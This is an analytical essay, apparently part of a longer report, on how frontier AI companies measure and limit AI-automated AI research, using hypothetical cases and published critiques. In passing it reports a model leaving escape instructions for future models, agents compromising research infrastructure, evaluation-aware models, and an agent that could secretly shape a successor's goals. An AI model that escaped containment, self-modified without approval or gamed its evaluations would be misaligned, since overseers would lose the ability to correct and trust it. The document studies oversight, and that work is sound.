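Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier. Better methods, not just larger training runs, must therefore have contributed a lot to the company's progress. But finding better methods also takes compute, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

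### When prediction and ability come apart

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values the loss as a research tool but points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The table illustrates this by comparing the losses of OpenAI's older models with their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
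|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is clearly less capable. An evaluator who tracked only the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much open-weight models improve without a fall in loss. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, so about half of the progress would not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

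In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but capability indexes showed no comparable change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR suggested on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, so better prediction does not raise scores at a fixed rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

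Capability indexes have their own weaknesses. They combine many benchmarks by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is, as examiners do when students sit different papers. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index and added its own benchmarks, most of them private. The two companies' benchmark sets overlap so little that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

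The size of the acceleration also depends on how one draws the trend. Another forum writer, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph behind METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fit the data quite well. The difference matters because a company can get a jump by training a larger model once, whereas faster growth needs a continuing cause. Both readings include some lasting acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models have since risen from 175.8 points in August to 186.3 in November, faster than the 29 points a year in METR's trend, but three models are too few to establish a new trend.

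Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but the cause is hard to identify. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning and more computing to run each model, and the models had begun to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have produced the acceleration without AI doing more of the research. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions, so some of the apparent general progress may be limited to the kinds of task that developers train for.

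The loss may become less informative if companies agree to limits based on it. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for good predictions. Making a model look less capable is harder because it usually means selling a worse product or lying about it. Kaplan would track several measures together, including how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain.

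### Why the companies' findings differ

Google DeepMind's finding seems to contradict the others. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

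The companies disagree partly because they measured different things. OpenAI's September figures mostly describe the work that goes into research, while Google DeepMind looked at the resulting models. Both findings may be true, since a company could have three agent-workdays for every human workday and still have a steady capability index. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's findings are harder to reconcile because both companies used an index of capabilities. However, their indexes contain different tests, and the companies may have started from different rates of progress.

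The companies also have to judge what caused a model's score. When a model scores above the trend after a year of added chips, staff and agents, nobody can tell from the score alone how much AI contributed. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's score to compute and organisation. Another company might have called a similar result evidence of automation, particularly under a policy like Anthropic's, which requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

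The difference may also be real. Anthropic may have better agents for this work, or its research may be easier to hand over to agents. Commercial interests could bias the published findings in either direction, since a reputation for fast progress attracts investors but crossing a threshold brings extra obligations.

Google DeepMind's account has since become less clear. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, or things may have changed since October. AI could also be a major factor while the pace stays the same. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without more research effort, and the agents may be supplying enough to keep the pace steady.

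## What each picture brings into view and what it leaves out

If AI can do much of a company's research but progress doesn't speed up, the company won't cross a threshold based on the pace of progress. Other kinds of thresholds have gaps too, and three hypothetical cases show some of them. In each case, the company has adopted all three frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has not yet crossed any threshold.

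### An agent rewrites its scaffold over a weekend

A company leaves a research agent running over a weekend. The agent edits its own scaffold, tests each version and raises its score on a set of research tasks from 40 to 70 per cent. Its weights do not change. Over the next few months, the company's models improve at the same rate as before because a shortage of chips is holding up most projects.

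Under OpenAI's framework, the new score might pass a threshold the company had set in advance as a sign of High capability. The company's safety advisers would then have to decide whether the agent's impact is equivalent to giving every researcher an extra engineer. The framework doesn't specify whether they should count the help the agent could give or only the help it has given so far. The Critical level is further off, since the improved agent is not yet a superhuman scientist and no generation of models has arrived sooner.

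Anthropic's threshold is not met either. An agent that fails 30 per cent of its test tasks cannot replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines as within a factor of five. The threshold would also be met if the company expected progress to double, but the weekend's result gives it little reason to expect that. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires faster progress, and its automation level requires an AI that can do all of a research team's work.

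So the event closest to Yudkowsky's picture, an AI rewriting itself, may trigger only a review. The 2024 Beijing red line would forbid it unless people had approved the rewrites and helped make them.

### Five agents double a company's pace

Another company uses five specialised agents. One suggests experiments, one writes code, one watches training runs, one analyses the results and one checks the others' work. None of them can carry out a project alone, so people choose the projects and pass work between the agents. The company's models now gain 20 points a year on its capability index, up from 10, while its staff and chips grow at the same rate as before.

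To apply Anthropic's test for pace, the company has to go through three steps:

1. It compares the 20 points with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If the earlier best was 10 points a year, 20 is enough. If it was 12, the company needs 24.
2. It asks whether automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Since staff and chips grew as usual, it could.
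3. It asks whether the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. If the company expects to stay at 20 points a year, the answer is unclear.

"Doubling the pace" can also mean making progress twice as fast as people would have managed alone. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, and that progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, but the agents keep it at 10. In its notes on the July 2026 revision, Anthropic states that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend might simply continue. It also admits that the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

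The company does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. A generation of model improvement that took 20 weeks now takes 10, while the threshold is four, and none of the agents is a superhuman scientist. The company has probably reached the High threshold in substance, but that threshold concerns the impact of a single model. If all five agents run on the same model, their combined effect is attributed to that model. If they run on five different models, it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether their effects should be added together. Google DeepMind's acceleration level probably applies, if doubling the pace counts as "substantially" faster.

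### Ten companies rent a rival's model

A developer sells access to a model that is very good at research engineering. Ten other AI companies use it, and each company's models begin to improve 1.5 times as fast as before. The seller is short of chips, so its own models improve no faster.

Each customer falls below Anthropic's twofold threshold. A generation that took 20 weeks now takes about 13, still far more than the four weeks OpenAI specifies. OpenAI's High threshold covers help for the developer's own researchers, so a seller using that framework would not count its customers' gains. The customers' frameworks mainly cover models they develop themselves, and it is unclear whether customers would have to assess a model they rent.

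Anthropic's wording does not specify whether progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" means progress in one company's models or everyone's. The distinction makes little difference at 1.5 times the pace, but it would matter if the customers began to build on one another's discoveries. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the most likely to be reached, because its wording does not restrict the faster progress to one company. The seller would still need its customers' private data to know whether that had happened.

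After two years, all ten customers have made three years of progress. If they include the leading developers, the best models have improved faster too. If they all started well behind, the frontier may not have moved any faster, but many more companies are now close to it.

| Threshold | Weekend rewrite | Five agents | Ten customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Unclear; the score may start a review | Probably; unclear if the agents use different models | Not for the seller; unclear for the customers |
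| OpenAI, Critical | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, staff | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, pace | No | Yes on the numbers; unclear if the pace then levels off | Not for any one company; unclear whose progress counts |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Only if the agent can do a whole team's work | No | No |

### What evaluators see when they watch one system

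An evaluator who has a single self-improving system in mind would immediately notice the weekend rewrite, because the agent changed itself while nobody was there. The rewrite leaves an old version and a new one, and on Monday morning somebody can refuse to use the new one. This allows a simple rule that a person must approve any change a system makes to itself before the change goes into use. Nothing comparable happens with the five agents, whose effect builds up over months.

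This picture also directs attention to what a system is trying to do. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions an OpenAI model that, during a test of its hacking skills, reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment measures. It is still unclear what the instructions said or where the model put them, so they are weak evidence of a lasting plan. But a company that measured only the pace of its research would have had no reason to look for them.

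The same evaluator could easily miss the five agents, because each is a limited tool when tested alone. Their effect depends on how they work together and on the people who connect them. If the company replaced those people with a sixth agent, it might come close to successor-building, even though the original five agents hadn't changed.

Testing a single copy of a model also leaves out how many copies the available computing power can run. Suppose each copy does a tenth of an engineer's work, once people have corrected its mistakes. Ten copies do the work of one engineer and ten thousand do the work of a thousand, but the model's test score is the same in both cases.

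Gradual change is also hard to see this way. A company could automate one of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list each month and finish the list in a little over five years, without there being any day on which a system began to improve itself.

### What evaluators see when they watch the research

Someone who watches the research as a whole would notice the five agents and also ask how the faster pace affects human review. If engineers merge eight times as much code and spend the same hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth as much review time. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. This could restore coverage, but the company would then rely on AI to check AI.

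This picture also makes concentration of power easier to see. Fist and colleagues worry that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, giving the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. If a company holds back its best model for six months, the public is six months of progress behind, but if the pace of progress doubles, the same delay leaves the public behind by what used to be a year of progress. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with the models. An evaluation of the model's goals might not reveal this danger, since the model could be doing what the chief executive wants.

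Figures on pace don't measure what a particular model intends. The company's index might still rise by 20 points a year even if the coding agent were secretly shaping the next model's goals.

It is also hard to work out which model caused a speed-up. If removing any one of the five agents cuts the company's pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times, each agent appears responsible for 80 per cent of the gain, and the five shares add up to 400 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because the agents depend on one another. There is therefore no correct way to divide the credit, and it is not obvious which model a rule restricting "the model responsible" would apply to.

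### Whether other categories cover intentions

Developers can reply that a research threshold doesn't have to cover a model's intentions because other parts of their frameworks do. OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, Google DeepMind has levels for misalignment, and Anthropic has a separate row for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's row covers the danger that figures on pace leave out, and also covers models that could manipulate the evidence people use to judge safety.

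The reply works fairly well for the five agents. Anthropic's row would probably apply to them, because the company relies on them heavily and they have access to its training code. The row refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so an evaluator can consider what the agents could do together.

The row applies to systems that people rely on and that have access to sensitive material. The weekend agent may meet neither condition during the experiment, so the assessment might come only when the company puts it to work, after it has rewritten itself many times. Responsibility for the rented model is divided. A hidden bias in it could affect the next models of ten companies, but the seller doesn't see all the work its customers do, and the customers can't inspect the weights.

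It is also unclear whether anyone can measure intentions well enough. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show. People and other models also had more trouble spotting misbehaviour from what Astra wrote than from what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Anthropic likewise offers no guarantees about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If later models continue in this direction, faster research will produce hard-to-assess models sooner and leave less time to develop better tests. The two categories therefore affect each other even though they are in separate rows.

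Anthropic partly accounts for this. Once a company crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends a stronger case that the company's models have no dangerous goals, and wants the people making that case to consider that AI may have manipulated much of the evidence. In its row for self-improvement at High, OpenAI lists only security controls. The reply is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, though even Anthropic's stronger standard applies only above a threshold that the ten customers never reach.

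### The case against OpenAI's red line

Of these tests, only OpenAI's Critical threshold has a stated response of halting development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threshold is triggered too late, that OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met, and that nobody can measure what it describes.

The complaint about lateness is based on how much progress a company would make before meeting OpenAI's requirement of a fivefold pace for "several months". If that means six months, the company will have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, or about three years including the progress made while speeding up to that pace. The essay's author also expects that a company at five times the old pace would soon reach ten or twenty. The author thinks the leading indicator, a superhuman research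 scientist, gives no useful warning because by then the model already surpasses the best people.

OpenAI's High threshold gives an earlier warning, but it does not limit the pace of research. A company could remain at High, with the required security in place, while its research went three or four times faster.

The complaint about self-certification is that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement. A practical reason for the difference is that an outside laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, while evidence about the pace of research is in a company's private records. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders enough access to reach a view, even if it withholds much of the evidence from the public.

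The essay notes that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or explained how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods double the efficiency of pretraining every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range. The author suggests that, with this much uncertainty, even a fivefold acceleration over several months might go undetected.

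That seems overstated, because a fivefold change is larger than a threefold range, although an estimate from a few months of data would be less certain than the long-run one. A doubling would be much easier to miss. The essay prefers Anthropic's twofold threshold because it would be crossed earlier. But it is harder to tell when a company has crossed a lower threshold, so addressing the essay's complaint about lateness makes the measurement problem worse.

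The proposed remedy is to halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. The author chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference, and would have an independent body make the decision. This is much more concrete than OpenAI's wording. But METR's tasks could not measure much beyond 16 hours when it tested Mythos Preview, and two months of full-time work is about twenty times as long. The remedy also tests one model at a time, so the five agents would stay well below the threshold, since none can do a project alone.

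In the replies beneath the essay, one commenter argues for stopping at once because each new model makes a later pause harder. The answer given there is that a line in the future is more politically acceptable. OpenAI's later proposals address part of the complaint about self-certification. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

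### When the chips move to another model

Even a threshold that everyone could measure would do little to limit the pace of AI research if the response applied to only one model. The best evidence comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking abilities and most of the computing the Astra class lost went to other models.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other only if the other models had been using about three times as much computing as the Astra class. The total therefore fell by only about 2 per cent.

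By contrast, a restriction three weeks earlier sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning while teams adapted. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the software environments for training, then restored it with tighter controls. Researchers could not avoid this restriction by switching models, because many of them shared the service.

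The Astra figures cover one week, one company and one type of training. They also measure only how many chips were in use. Research could have slowed while that number held steady, because researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on an older one. The period was also not typical, because before the August restrictions most of the Astra computing in these figures had gone to testing safety and security improvements.

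Still, the figures give reason for caution about any halt called because of self-improvement. If OpenAI stopped developing a Critical model but moved its chips to other models, it could keep finding better methods and apply them when the halt ended. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of progress should include what companies do with computing power that comes under new controls.

### Proposals that cover every developer

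A company that stops all of its research also has to contend with rivals that continue. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dividing its policy in two in February 2026. One column of the policy's table lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic promises security projects, central logs, alignment assessments and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. It thinks each developer should make a strong argument that neither the best-resourced governments nor the developer's own insiders could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

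This approach draws on both pictures, since the trigger is about research and part of the response is about a model's goals. The main objection is that the stricter part of the response may never take effect. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or to matching its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. If two companies with this policy were level and neither knew much about the other's safeguards, the policy would not require either to wait. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know whether its conditions for delaying or matching are met, though it could still choose to pause.

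In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

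The signatories were clearly thinking about research automation across the industry. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Such tools would be relevant to the ten customers, whom company-level thresholds might all miss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back.

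Fist and colleagues object that the statement is vague and that its request could cover almost any policy. They say it gives no specific evidence that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous or that pacing is the right response. They find some support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly but consider the claims about danger and pacing much harder to assess. They propose that governments identify which automated research activities carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to society's defences or to the wider use of existing AI.

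The movement of chips weakened OpenAI's restriction on Astra, whereas this plan aims to move chips, and governments would influence where they go. The plan applies to activities, so nobody has to decide which of five agents caused a doubling. To make compliance checkable, Fist and colleagues want the government and industry to develop verification technology and build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. They also recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, and joint work with China on guidelines for rapid progress.

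Their 23 recommendations are mostly preparations that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. The weakness is that they leave the thresholds for later, and these have been the hardest part for every company so far. Moving chips to commercial products might also slow research less than it seems to, because the company could spend the revenue on more chips.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, starts from the finished model instead. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the common measure.

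Pachocki had proposed such limits a week earlier, and wrote that the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". The proposal is therefore closer to the picture of a single system, although it concerns what a model can do, not whether it changes itself. This is a notable choice for OpenAI because in June, as The Decoder reports, Altman and Pachocki had predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also set a goal of keeping people in the self-improvement loop.

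OpenAI has not proposed a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that it has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. There may be little time to settle the details. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and OpenAI's models would reach that range in about five to six months at the rate METR calculated for 2026.

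*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a practical flaw in the yardstick. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, so they get better scores per token and would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on the same post, raises a more serious objection. Developers who agree not to train models beyond a certain ability can still use automated research to find better methods. Those methods accumulate while the limit holds, so a company could go far past it very quickly once it was lifted, or a rival could steal the methods and ignore the limit. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing companies use, or require delays before they deploy new models. A cap on a company's total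 computing would still have applied when OpenAI moved its chips from Astra to other models. It would do much less to limit the weekend agent, which improved using computing the company already had.
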